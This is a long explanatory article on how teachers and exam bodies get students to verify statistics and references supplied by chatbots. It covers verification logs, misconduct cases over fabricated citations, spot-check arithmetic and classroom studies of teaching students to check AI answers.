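| "31% of teenagers skip breakfast" | Survey report, page 14 | "no breakfast on at least three of the previous five school days" | "Teenagers" became "pupils aged 15 to 17 at public schools in the capital" |

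A student who never opened the report would struggle to fill in the last three columns. A chatbot could invent the entries, but the teacher can quickly find out by checking the page number.

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents the main British exam boards. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) requires students who use a chatbot as a source of information to save their questions and its answers in a form that nobody can edit, such as a screenshot, and hand them in with a short explanation of how they used it. The teacher can then see whether a student corrected the chatbot's wording or copied it, but not whether the student opened the sources it cited.

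A two-source rule requires students to find each figure in two places outside the chatbot. JCQ requires verification but doesn't set a number of sources. A second source can expose a misprint in the first, but not if both copied the same agency's figure. Many statistics have only one origin. If nobody else has surveyed breakfast habits in Norland's capital, a student following a strict two-source rule has to look for a copy of the same figure. Requiring the originating source, and a second measurement where one exists, would work better.

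### Annotated bibliographies and oral defences

In an annotated bibliography, the student adds a note to each reference about what the work contains and how the essay uses it. The notes can help a teacher enforce a rule such as the one in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Generative AI*, which tells students to read any source an AI tool cites before using it.

Notes that could describe any paper on the topic are little evidence that a student has read the one cited. A teacher can ask for specific details, such as the number of people surveyed and the page where the essay's statistic appears. A chatbot that has the document can also supply these details, but one answering from memory will often get them wrong, and the teacher can check them.

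In an oral defence, the student answers questions about the work. The College Board, which runs the American SAT, includes this in AP Seminar, a high school research course. Its *AP Capstone Diploma Program Policies* require students to explain their thinking in short conversations while they research and outline their essays. A student who doesn't complete these conversations scores zero for the task. In a companion course, AP Research, students meet the teacher and keep a portfolio documenting their process.

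The IB leaves more to the teacher. Its *Evaluating 13 scenarios of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in student coursework* (2024) allows students to ask AI to suggest references, but not to copy quotations the AI found unless they have read the sources. A teacher who doubts that a student has read a source can ask the student about it. Teachers don't have to prove that AI wrote an essay, and if in doubt they can have the student redo the task under supervision.

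However, a student can discuss an essay well even if its figures are wrong. For example, a student can explain clearly why it matters that 38% of Norland's teenagers skip breakfast, even though the true figure is 31%. A better test is to have the student open the source and find the number. At ten minutes per student, such conversations would take five hours for a class of 30.

Timing also matters. In an OIA case, *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student received zero after an oral examination and appealed, partly because so much time had passed since they handed in the work. The OIA found the complaint justified. The College Board's conversations happen during the research, while students still remember where they found their information.

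### Bans on citing the chatbot

Rollins College tells students to find the original source of any facts or data, read its full text and use that instead of citing an AI. JCQ rejects a reference that names only "ChatGPT", just as it would reject one that names only "Google" instead of the web page.

Citation guides give similar advice about facts. The Modern Language Association (MLA) publishes the citation style that many humanities teachers require. The University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez's *MLA 9th Edition Style Guide* reports that MLA advises students to click through to the sources a chatbot cites and to cite those. MLA treats Google's AI Overviews as search results, which students can't cite as a work. It does provide a format for citing a chatbot's own words, which makes sense in an essay about how ChatGPT interprets *Mansfield Park*.

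A ban on citing chatbots can make checking harder for the teacher if it is the only rule. A student who copies "Norland Health Institute, 2023" from a chatbot's answer has obeyed the ban, but the essay doesn't show that a chatbot was involved. JCQ avoids this by requiring students to acknowledge the chatbot as well as reference the sources.

### Who answers for an error

These rules make students responsible for the chatbot's errors. JCQ requires students to verify the sources a chatbot gives. If it gives none, they must verify the content independently and reference the sources they used. The American Psychological Association (APA), whose citation style is common in the social sciences, wants writers to verify the accuracy of AI-generated text and "take responsibility for it", as Augusta University quotes it. Seneca Polytechnic holds students responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness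 of any AI content they use in assessments.

The University of Kentucky's *2025 Guidelines and Recommendations for Generative AI in Instructional Contexts*, first issued in 2023 and revised in April 2025, advise students to review all AI output for accuracy, and give the same advice to instructors who use AI to prepare lessons. The university lets each instructor choose a policy, from no AI to free use, and recommends that students who are allowed to use AI record the tool, model, date and purpose.

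Exam bodies also give teachers duties. Under JCQ's rules, a teacher who suspects undeclared AI content and accepts the work without investigating is probably committing malpractice too. The College Board has teachers affirm, to the best of their knowledge, that the work is authentic. In England, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), from the exams regulator Ofqual, advises exam boards to consider setting clear rules on acceptable AI use and having students complete declarations before an assessment. If nothing adequately reduces the risk, the boards may have to replace the assessment.

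Much of this official attention goes to whether the work is the student's own, but a student can write every word of an essay and still include a false statistic. JCQ describes six misconduct cases as examples for schools. All six concern undeclared AI text or translation, and none was decided on the basis of a wrong figure or an invented reference.

### False references in misconduct cases

A false reference can be evidence that a student used AI, or an offence in itself. JCQ treats references that nobody can find as one of 16 possible signs of AI misuse, alongside American spelling and a lack of local knowledge.

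A false reference suggests that a student used a chatbot but doesn't prove it, because people garbled references long before chatbots existed. Another OIA case, *AI and academic misconduct*, shows how hard this can be to settle. Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking program, had flagged a postgraduate's essay as largely AI-generated, and the essay included hallucinated references. The student denied using AI and blamed mistakes in recording a large number of sources. The university saw the correct sources and earlier drafts but still upheld the allegation and failed the student for the module.

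Kentucky advises against using AI detectors to decide such cases, because the detectors can flag honest work and students can evade them. A reference is easier to investigate than writing style, since anyone can look for the cited work, but if the work doesn't exist, that still doesn't show who invented it.

Some institutions treat a false reference as an offence in itself. Edith Cowan University (2025), in Australia, classes made-up sources as "fabrication", a serious form of misconduct, and gives no marks to work that has no basis because its references are fake. The College Board gives a zero for any component that includes fabricated data, sources or authors. In an AP Seminar team presentation, the whole team gets the zero, even if only one student used an invented study.

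Some definitions require intent. The University of Findlay's *Fabrication* covers only "intentional" falsification or invention, and JCQ's list of misuse includes references that are "intentionally incomplete or misleading". Findlay's rule could still apply to a student who believed the chatbot, because its examples include listing a source the student hasn't consulted, and a student who pastes in an unopened reference knows they haven't consulted it. Another example is citing information that didn't come from the source indicated, which could cover citing a real report for the 31% when the report doesn't contain that figure.

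Universities have punished students for invented references. At Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to Academic Jobs, an appeal panel went through a student's essay paragraph by paragraph and looked at how the student had written it. The panel found 14 false citations or pieces of data, and in July 2025 it upheld a mark of zero. At the University of Hong Kong, a published paper cited nonexistent works generated by AI. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Lead to Academic Misconduct at University of Hong Kong* (2025) collects news reports of disciplinary action against a doctoral student and the departure of the social scientist Paul Yip as associate dean.

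Academics disagree about how serious it is to cite invented references. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, a former *Stanford Law Review* editor argues that invented references do little damage because they are so obviously wrong, and that misreporting a real source is much worse. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, thinks citing invented references might amount to misconduct if it is repeated and shows intent. The editor is right that misreported sources are harder to catch, but invented references are probably not so obvious, since most of those in biology preprints seem to survive peer review.

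The law can be unclear too. Danish law defines fabrication in research as making up data without disclosing it. University Post, a University of Copenhagen newspaper, reports that Professor Hans Bonde submitted a manuscript with ten fictitious passages and references, including one to a work by "John Doe". Whether that counts as fabrication depends on whether a reference is data. Thomas Riis, a law professor at the same university, finds it hard to see why a reference wouldn't count as data.

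### What a spot check catches

Few teachers can check every figure in every essay, but they can check a sample. Suppose an essay has 12 figures, two of them wrong, and the teacher checks three at random. There are 220 ways to choose three figures from 12, and 120 of them include only correct figures. The chance of catching at least one error is therefore

1 − 120/220 ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

The table gives the chance for other numbers of errors and checks.

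| Wrong figures among 12 | Teacher checks 1 | Teacher checks 3 | Teacher checks 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 77% |
| 4 | 33% | 75% | 97% |

If two of the 12 figures are wrong, the teacher would have to check eight for a 90% chance of finding an error, so an essay that passes a check of three may easily contain errors. The calculation also assumes that the teacher recognizes every error in the sample. A teacher who only looks for the number on the page will not notice if the essay applies it to the wrong population or definition. If the teacher notices half of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding one by checking three figures falls from 45% to 24%.

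Spot checks work better as a deterrent. If a student hands in four such essays in a year, each with two errors, and the teacher checks three figures in each and recognizes any errors among them, the teacher has about a 91% chance of catching the student at least once. Teachers can improve the odds by deliberately including some figures that chatbots get wrong more often, such as recent or local ones.

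A teacher who makes three checks on each of 30 essays, at five minutes per check, spends seven and a half hours. If a log with page numbers cut each check to one minute, the total would be an hour and a half. The time saved alone would make the log worth requiring, even if some students filled it in carelessly.

### Help from libraries and schools

Librarians can help before a student has any figures to verify. The IB suggests that students take the key terms a chatbot produces to a teacher or school librarian and use them to plan a proper search. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, an account of chemistry students' work with AI citations, describes wrong and invented references as a more immediate risk than chatbots doing students' work for them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, summarizes recent audits of published papers, including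 an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

Invented references also waste the time of people asked for the works. *Journal Submissions Riddled With AI-Created Fake Citations* describes a professor who asked the researchers Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a 2023 paper on instructional presence and learner success that they had never written. The reference was in perfect APA format, with a DOI that led to an error page. A librarian asked for such a work may have to search several catalogues before concluding that it doesn't exist. A student can shorten the search by mentioning that the reference came from a chatbot.

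Many libraries publish online guides to citing AI, but these go out of date. Royal Roads University points students to a series of APA posts that began in September 2025, while Seneca Polytechnic's guide refers to APA's earlier advice on citing ChatGPT. Maricopa calls its advice interim. Students should check a guide's date and follow their teacher's instructions where these differ from the guide.

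Teachers need training too, at least to remind them to discuss AI with students. In one of JCQ's six cases, a school had warned its students about plagiarism but never about AI tools. Two of them still received zero marks for the affected parts of their coursework, and one explained that help from the teacher had been "too infrequent". JCQ now supplies presentations for staff and a poster for students. The *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026), published on the British government's website, asked school leaders in March to find out which of their qualifications include coursework and to brief their staff. The College Board requires 30 hours of training before anyone teaches AP Seminar or AP Research, though the training covers the whole course. At Kentucky, a teaching centre runs workshops on AI, and the guidelines advise instructors to show students how to use it instead of assuming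 that they already know.

Students without paid subscriptions are at a disadvantage in the answers they get. Kentucky says free chatbots have improved, but the more powerful models may still cost money. However, students can usually check an official statistic with only a search engine and the agency's website. National statistical offices publish most of their main tables for free, and Google's Data Commons is also free.

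Journal articles are harder to get. A student whose school has no subscriptions can look for the paper in a free archive such as PubMed Central, search for an earlier version on the author's page, or ask a public library to borrow a copy from another library. Many researchers will send their paper to a student who emails them. An abstract can confirm that a paper exists and sometimes gives its main statistic, but it often omits the definitions. A student who can get only the abstract is safer using another source.

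### Objections to the requirement

One objection is that students come to treat verification rules as a formality. The evidence on students' habits supports this, since people describe their own checking inaccurately and even the Hong Kong school's model log entry is vague. Teachers can address this by requiring details that are easy to check, such as a page number and the original wording, and then checking a few. The objection is probably fair where nobody follows up on the rule.

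For a single official statistic, getting the figure from a chatbot and then verifying it often takes longer than looking it up directly. The chatbot saves time mainly when the student doesn't know who publishes the figure. Teachers can reduce the work by asking for three well-documented figures instead of 12. Moderators' time is also a concern, as Ofqual warns that concentrating on detecting AI misuse may leave them less time for the rest of their work.

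Some critics think that any rule about how to use chatbots makes using them seem normal. Bate's son, a student at Durham University, was shocked that the course allowed AI at all, citing the environmental harm from data centres and the wish to think independently. Bate also quotes a University of Pennsylvania student newspaper editorial arguing that AI can only degrade education. The IB takes the opposite view and compares AI to calculators and spell checkers. Teachers can require verification without taking a side, by applying the rule to every statistic in an essay, whether it came from a chatbot, a newspaper or a textbook. Students who avoid AI then follow the same rule as everyone else, and nobody has to establish whether a figure came from a chatbot.

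The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Students who read slowly or work in a second language need more time to find a percentage in a long report and understand the notes below it. They may also be less able to recognize a bad answer. In *Using Generative AI with Healthy Skepticism*, Rich Ross, a statistics professor at the University of Virginia, describes asking ChatGPT how often the letter "s" appears in "statistics". It confidently gave several wrong answers. Current chatbots would probably count correctly, but Ross's conclusion that students have to understand a topic before they can tell a good answer from a bad one still applies.

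Doing some of the checking in class would help weaker students, because a teacher or librarian could help with the first few figures. Teachers could also give these students a short list of suitable sources and mark the quality of the check as well as the result. Dropping the requirement wouldn't help them, since they would still hand in the chatbot's errors. It is unclear how much of the gap the extra support would close.

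### Starting from official data

Teachers can avoid much of this work by having students first find the figure in an official table or report, then use the chatbot only to explain it. A student with the Norland report open might ask the chatbot what a sampling error is, or why researchers count missed breakfasts over five school days instead of one.

Ross gave ChatGPT an exam question about designing a study of library fines, and it produced a clear, correct answer with more detail than a student would usually give. The College Board allows students to use AI to confirm their understanding of a difficult text, as long as they read the sources directly.

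With this approach, the student doesn't have to track down references the chatbot invented or percentages it may have gotten wrong. The explanation can still be wrong, as some of the model's conclusions were in Google's test with official tables, so the student should compare it with the report's own notes. This is easier with the report already open.

Starting from official data requires students to know where to look. A beginner may not know that a health institute surveys breakfast habits, and official websites can be confusing. Teachers can supply a list of agencies, or let students ask a chatbot which body is likely to publish the figure without asking for the figure itself. For unemployment, population or school attendance, using official data will usually be quicker and safer than verifying a chatbot's answer. For topics that no public agency measures, students will have to search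 more widely and fully check the chatbot's suggestions.

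## Teaching students to check, and the evidence that it works

Many teachers introduce checking by having students find an error in a chatbot's answer. They often report that students are surprised, but hardly anyone has measured whether those students check more afterwards. The largest trials tested lessons on judging ordinary websites instead.

### Catching a chatbot in an error

C.W. Howell, who taught religious studies at Elon University in the United States, had a student who unknowingly put sources and quotations invented by ChatGPT into a paper. Howell responded in 2023 with an assignment on ChatGPT's flaws and described it in *To Educate Students about AI, Make Them Use It*. Each student had ChatGPT write an essay, graded it as a professor would, and noted which sources it had invented or misused. All 63 essays contained made-up information and errors. Most students were surprised,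 and many thought less of ChatGPT afterwards.

Anna Mills ran a more guided exercise that autumn in a first-year composition course at Cañada College, a community college. ChatGPT had supplied 20 surprising claims about AI, including one that AI can dream, with a source for each. Students read Mills's notes on five of the claims and then checked the other 15, looking for each source and comparing it with ChatGPT's summary. The exercise took about two hours. One cited author, "Yann Bengio", was a blend of two real AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

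Mills acknowledges that the students seemed more interested in discussing the claims than in checking them, and that most worked alone although the plan was for small groups. Next time, Mills intended to have students rate how exaggerated each claim seemed before and after checking it.

A librarian and chemistry instructors at the University of Michigan collected more data in two upper-level courses, where students wrote essays with ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own U-M GPT and had to verify every reference the chatbot suggested. The students first attended a library lecture on invented references and how to check details in databases. According to the University of Michigan Library, 47% of the 456 references had at least one fabricated element, typically the year, issue or volume.

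The library names the chatbots but not the model versions. The models probably date from spring 2025 or earlier, because Sevryugina and Vargas (2025) had presented an earlier count from the project by then, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI Generated Sources in Scientific Literature*. In that count of 483 references, 26% were fabricated and 20% were real works with wrong details. If the later count had a similar mix, a student could have corrected more than two in five of the flawed references instead of discarding them.

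Many students spent over an hour checking references and working the chatbot's text into their own. They had explicit instructions to correct their reference lists, but 49% of the final essays still contained fabricated references.

There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the lecture and the practice reduced the share of essays with fabricated references. Howell's and Mills's accounts have the same limitation, and neither reports whether the students later checked their own work more carefully. The exercises show that chatbots made errors in realistic assignments and that students could find many of them, but not that finding errors in class leads to a habit of checking. The Michigan essays are a reason to doubt that it does.

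The map demonstration in Charleston provides even less evidence, because it was shown to teachers and principals. Amanda Bickerstaff, founder of AI for Education, which trains schools to use AI, presented it at a district symposium that 2 News' *Education AI Literacy* (2026) dates to 22 July 2026. The map misspelled Mali, labelled Egypt "Sopth" and put "Africa" where Libya should be. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration for teaching children not to trust AI too much, according to Gecker and Bynum's *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (2026). The district's new course for middle and high school students uses an example closer to their work, in which a chatbot helps with a research paper and may make up studies.

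Bickerstaff's organization, AI for Education, also publishes *Hallucination Detective*, a 90-minute lesson for grades 7 to 12. Students examine a real case, design a test to make a chatbot hallucinate, check its answers and present ways to reduce the risk. The lesson page lists learning goals but no results.

*Fact-Checking Google's AI Overviews With Students* (Ofgang, 2026) describes an assignment, still new in October, in which Erik Ofgang's students test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Students ask about subjects they know well, such as their school, their local train or a favourite team, until they find a falsehood. They then check the sources and explain what went wrong. Ofgang finds that students know in theory that AI makes mistakes but still insist that something is correct because AI told them so, though an error about their own school is harder to dismiss.

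### Trials of lateral reading

Researchers have tested lessons in lateral reading, the fact-checkers' habit of leaving a site to see what others say about it, on a much larger scale. In one trial, high school teachers received training and then taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) compared these teachers' students with a matched control group in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*. The research group's later summary, which has the same title, describes the trial as cluster-randomized, meaning that whole groups, such as classes, were randomly assigned to take the lessons or not.

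The researchers measured how well students judged the credibility of online content, and the classes that were taught to do this improved significantly. In an article in DLN News, the team says the ability of 12th-graders in Lincoln, Nebraska, "nearly doubled" after six hours of teaching. A doubling could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, so that phrase alone doesn't show how well the students did afterward. The Stanford Graduate School of Education notes that the lessons came from a free curriculum developed by the same research group, so a trial by outsiders would be stronger evidence. Still, ordinary teachers gave the lessons in an ordinary course, which makes the result more useful to other schools than one from a laboratory.

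A Canadian curriculum called CTRL-F is closer to what a student with a doubtful statistic needs, because it teaches students to trace information to its original context as well as to investigate sources. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 middle and high school students who took it and found that they came to prefer lateral reading and to use it more. The distinction between preference and use matters because students often say they check when they don't.

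Only 316 of these students were in classes with a matched control group, which had 287 students. The evidence that the lessons caused the change therefore comes from about 600 students. Some time after the course, 994 of the CTRL-F students (44%) took another test. If these students were keener or attended more often than the rest, their results would overstate how long the skill lasts.

Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested similar lessons in an online college course that students worked through in their own time, and concluded that students could learn the fact-checkers' strategies this way.

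These trials support teaching lateral reading, but they mostly concern whether a website deserves trust, not whether a figure matches its source. The students also started from a web page rather than a chatbot's answer.

### Trials of lessons about chatbots

Trials with chatbots are fewer and much smaller. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text, which students spent about four minutes on, explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, and included screenshots of its errors. The control text gave only a general introduction.

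All the students then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four right and four wrong. For each puzzle, they either accepted the answer or rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves.

| | Longer text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right answers rejected | 37% | 19% |

The seven-point difference in how often students accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the increase in how often they rejected right answers is statistically significant. Counting both kinds of error, students who read the longer text misjudged about 43% of ChatGPT's answers, while the other students misjudged about 38%.

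Puppart and Aru conclude that overreliance is hard to reduce and that even a larger study would probably find a small effect. Their data are too sparse to support that prediction, since the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the share of wrong answers accepted to a 13-point rise. They also cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text did reduce overreliance, though it used a different AI system and university students. The four minutes of reading that Puppart and Aru tested is also a very weak form of teaching.

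A longer lesson had better results in France. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned how language models produce text and why they fail. They also practised judging whether a reply met their goal and deciding what to do if it didn't. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot.

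Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information, so they tended to produce poor replies. Pupils could use the suggested question or write their own.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete question | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a complete question | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting an incomplete question | 59% | 28% |
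| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils from the workshop also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's replies were correct. They showed less sign of the general distrust seen in Estonia, since they accepted nearly as many of the complete questions as the other pupils did. But the study was too small to establish that the workshop affected pupils' responses to the two types of question differently.

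Classes attended the workshop according to their timetable rather than by random assignment, so those that attended may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less interested than the rest, their absence made the workshop look more effective. AI for Education, the organization behind Hallucination Detective, writes in *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* that the study is an "initial proof point" for short courses, but acknowledges that it is small and its gains modest.

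The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, and Clerc and colleagues did not test that skill. Asking the chatbot another question can improve an explanation of a science problem, but it can't verify a statistic.

### Students who check facts but not references

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, came closer to testing what students do with facts and sources. They gave 19 high school students a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations during a summer course in June 2025. Before and after the lesson, the students answered questions about current events and found ten links to support one side of a debate. They could use a search engine, a chatbot without web search, or anything else.

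Before the lesson, all 19 students agreed that chatbots can produce false information. But when the chatbot answered a question about current events, they compared the answer with another source only 26% of the time, although 71% of its answers were wrong.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Students with every current-events answer right | 10 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Students who submitted at least one nonexistent source | 7 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

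The improvement on current events is large, though the second round had two questions instead of four, which made a perfect score easier. The smaller change in references could be due to chance. Three of the four students who still submitted nonexistent sources had just checked their answers about current events, so they knew how to check.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Searching for one fact takes about as much effort as asking a chatbot, while checking ten links is tedious. The students had also learned straight away which of their first answers about current events were wrong, but had no such feedback on their links. Four students switched from the chatbot to a search engine because it had given them a wrong answer, and one said it "lied to me".

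Both explanations are plausible, but the study had no control group and didn't test them separately. The explanations still suggest an easy improvement to exercises like Michigan's. Instructors could have students check three references, tell them the same day which were fabricated, and then assign the full essay.

Students' own view of their progress is a poor measure of how well such lessons work. In the Estonian trial, students who read the longer text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they didn't use its answers any better. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits didn't predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored. Knowing more about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which AI-literate users overestimated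 their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

### Warnings and help inside the chatbot

A warning shown with an answer reaches every student without a lesson. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), participants answered questions with help from an AI system whose output contained no hallucinations, a low level of them or a high level. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

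| Hallucination level | No warning | Standard warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| Low | 64% | 81% |
| High | 56% | 69% |

The warning helped when the output contained errors and did little harm otherwise. Warnings tailored to the specific output helped more, especially at the high level. But tailoring requires software that can already flag likely errors, and a chatbot that could reliably identify its own errors could correct them or decline to answer.

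The general warning worked better here than in most of the research Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. They conclude that such warnings probably do less to reduce reliance on hallucinations than drawing attention to riskier content and making it practical to check. For an essay, this would mean marking each percentage and reference and linking it to the exact page of the source.

The wording of the chatbot's replies can also prompt checking. Before the lesson in Li and colleagues' study, students checked three of 16 answers that the chatbot stated plainly and three of the four that came with advice to verify them, though four is a very small sample. In a larger test, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. The effects on learning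 were mixed, and some learners stopped using the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners notice faulty logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often.

*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing search results beside a chatbot's answer helps people detect hallucinations but also lowers their opinion of the chatbot. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason not to make errors easy to see, so schools can't count on chatbot makers to do it.

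Practice with an AI fact-checker may not build a lasting skill either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge over a month whether news headlines with images were real or fake, and discuss their judgements with an AI system. Participants did much better while the AI was helping, but their accuracy without help, measured after each discussion, fell by about eight percentage points from one session to the next. Fatigue may explain part of this decline, and judging news items is a different task from tracing a percentage to its source. Even so, teachers who have students practise with an AI tutor should also test them without it.

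### Absurd errors and ordinary ones

Students who learn from obvious errors, such as a map that labels Egypt "Sopth", may check only the answers that look strange and accept wrong percentages, which look ordinary.

Many adults already look for errors this way. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants reported experiencing hallucinations, and more than half of these named poor quality as the main sign. One said the hallucinations "contradicted common sense". But people can only describe the errors they noticed, and they would not notice a well-written false percentage. Catching absurd errors may also make them more confident that they would catch the others.

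Li and colleagues' students already knew that chatbots make things up, so a teacher would have little reason to use the map just to show such students that AI can be wrong, even if other lessons dealt with subtler errors. Ofgang's assignment uses more ordinary errors, such as a wrong train time, but students recognize them because they already know the right answer, which is rarely the case with a statistic.

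It may work better to show students that a false figure can look exactly like a true one. A teacher could put 24%, 31%, 38% and 43% on the board, have the class vote on which is the true share of teenagers who skip breakfast, and then open the survey report. The votes would probably be split, and students would see that they can't pick out the true figure by looking. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works better than the map.

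### Distrust of true answers

The Estonian trial raises a different worry, that lessons about errors make students doubt everything. Wineburg and Ziv present a related result as a success in a 2024 essay. Purdue University researchers showed people how AI struggled to recognize the faces of Black and brown people, and the participants became more sceptical of other AI responses. Whether this added scepticism is good depends on how many of those other responses were wrong.

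A test that contains only false answers can't distinguish careful students from those who reject everything. Suppose a teacher gives a class 20 figures from a chatbot, 15 true and five false. A student who rejects all 20 catches every false figure but makes 15 mistakes, while one who accepts all 20 makes five. A good test therefore counts both the false answers that students accept and the true ones they reject.

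The balance between the two depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The next table applies the Estonian students' acceptance and rejection rates to 100 answers, assuming those rates stay the same when errors become less common.

| Wrong answers in 100 | Text students read | False answers accepted | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Introduction only | 28 | 10 |
| 50 | Longer text | 24 | 18 |
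| 10 | Introduction only | 6 | 17 |
| 10 | Longer text | 5 | 33 |

If ten out of 100 chatbot answers were wrong, the longer text would prevent less than one acceptance of a wrong answer and add about 16 rejections of true ones. As chatbots become more accurate, lessons increasingly have to help students tell true answers from false ones instead of just making them warier.

The same arithmetic affects the field study of university quizzes. Zheng and colleagues counted 46 conversations in which students ignored correct advice and got the problem wrong, but only about 14 in which students followed wrong advice to a wrong answer. The researchers take this as further evidence of low reliance, but correct advice was also far more common than wrong advice. Students ignored correct advice and got the problem wrong in 22% of the conversations where it was available, and followed wrong advice to a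 wrong answer in 23% of the conversations where that was available, so the two mistakes were about equally likely.

Rejecting a true statistic usually does less harm than using a false one, provided the student then checks it. A student who doubts the 31% and traces it to the survey report loses a few minutes but gains a proper reference. The Estonian students couldn't check an answer this way; they could only accept it or solve the puzzle themselves. Doubt does harm when a student doesn't check, and instead drops a true figure or swaps it for a worse one.

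An exercise published by Project CORA, an online collection of research assignments, has students sort references into those that match a database record, those that differ from the record and those they can't find. If they can't find a reference, they try another database or the journal's site before drawing any conclusion, since every database has gaps.

Puppart and Aru recommend that lessons cover the tasks AI does reliably as well as its weaknesses. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) has students adapt their checking to the tool and task, on the grounds that checking everything equally wastes time and builds no judgement. This is sensible if students know how reliable the tool is. The course gives a hallucination rate of 30–50% for bibliographic details that a chatbot supplies from memory, but rates in recent tests vary far more widely between models,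 and such figures soon go out of date. For an assessed essay, a rule to check every number and reference is less efficient but easier to follow.

### When errors become rare

Howell's students found errors in every essay in 2023. In 2026, Ofgang warns that finding a falsehood in Google's AI Overviews can take a while, and cites an analysis for *The New York Times* that found them accurate about nine times in ten. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but live demonstrations of AI errors are becoming less dependable.

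If one answer in ten is wrong, a student must check ten answers on average to find an error, and about 35% of students will find none in their first ten. If one in 50 is wrong, about 82% will find none in their first ten. At that rate, five or six students in a class of 30 would see an error, and the rest might conclude that checking is a waste of time.

That conclusion would be partly reasonable, because checking becomes less valuable as the error rate falls. It is still risky for an essay with many figures, where small risks add up. Students may also relax faster than chatbots improve, since a long run of correct answers makes the next one feel safe. The classroom studies can't show how quickly this happens, because errors were so common in them. Half of ChatGPT's answers in the Estonian puzzles were wrong, as were most of the chatbot answers that Li and colleagues' students received. Students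 who check when errors are that common might not check after 19 correct answers in a row.

Teachers can avoid failed demonstrations by preparing the errors in advance, as Mills did with saved ChatGPT transcripts. In Common Sense's *How to SIFT with AI*, students use Caulfield's four moves to investigate a ready-made, AI-written article. Prepared material also lets the teacher choose how many items are false and include true ones. However, students may dismiss a transcript from 2023 as the work of a chatbot nobody uses any more, so teachers need to replace the examples regularly. Obscure local figures are a good source of new ones.

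The errors that remain are also changing. The University of New Mexico's *Citation Test* tells instructors that AI tools now fabricate less when asked to verify their sources, and suggests having the tool explain where its citations came from. The explanation isn't proof, but comparing it with the real record could be a good exercise. The University of Sydney's *When a real reference isn't real evidence* advises teachers to show students that finding a real source is not enough. An exercise in which students only look for nonexistent papers would mainly prepare them for the errors chatbots made in 2023.

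### General skill or subject knowledge

A librarian can teach students to check figures once for all subjects if the same few search habits work for any figure, but each teacher has to build checking into the course if it depends on understanding the topic.

Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, argue for teaching students search skills. They object to telling students to watch for anything that "sounds fishy", because students are in school because they don't know much yet. When one of them asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution, the answer was that a British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. A beginner who knows how to search can correct both claims, even though neither would seem odd.

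Times Higher Education's *Inoculating students against AI-generated scientific misinformation* similarly recommends training "competent outsiders", who lack specialist knowledge but can still evaluate scientific claims. The trials of lateral reading support this, since students improved without first studying the subject of each website. The comparison of professional fact-checkers with historians also supports it, because the fact-checkers judged the two medical organizations far better. Neither group consisted of medical experts, so the comparison doesn't show how a paediatrician would have done.

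The best evidence that subject knowledge matters comes from Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), in which 177 college students and adult learners studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that contained planted errors. They had an online textbook and a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. On average, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

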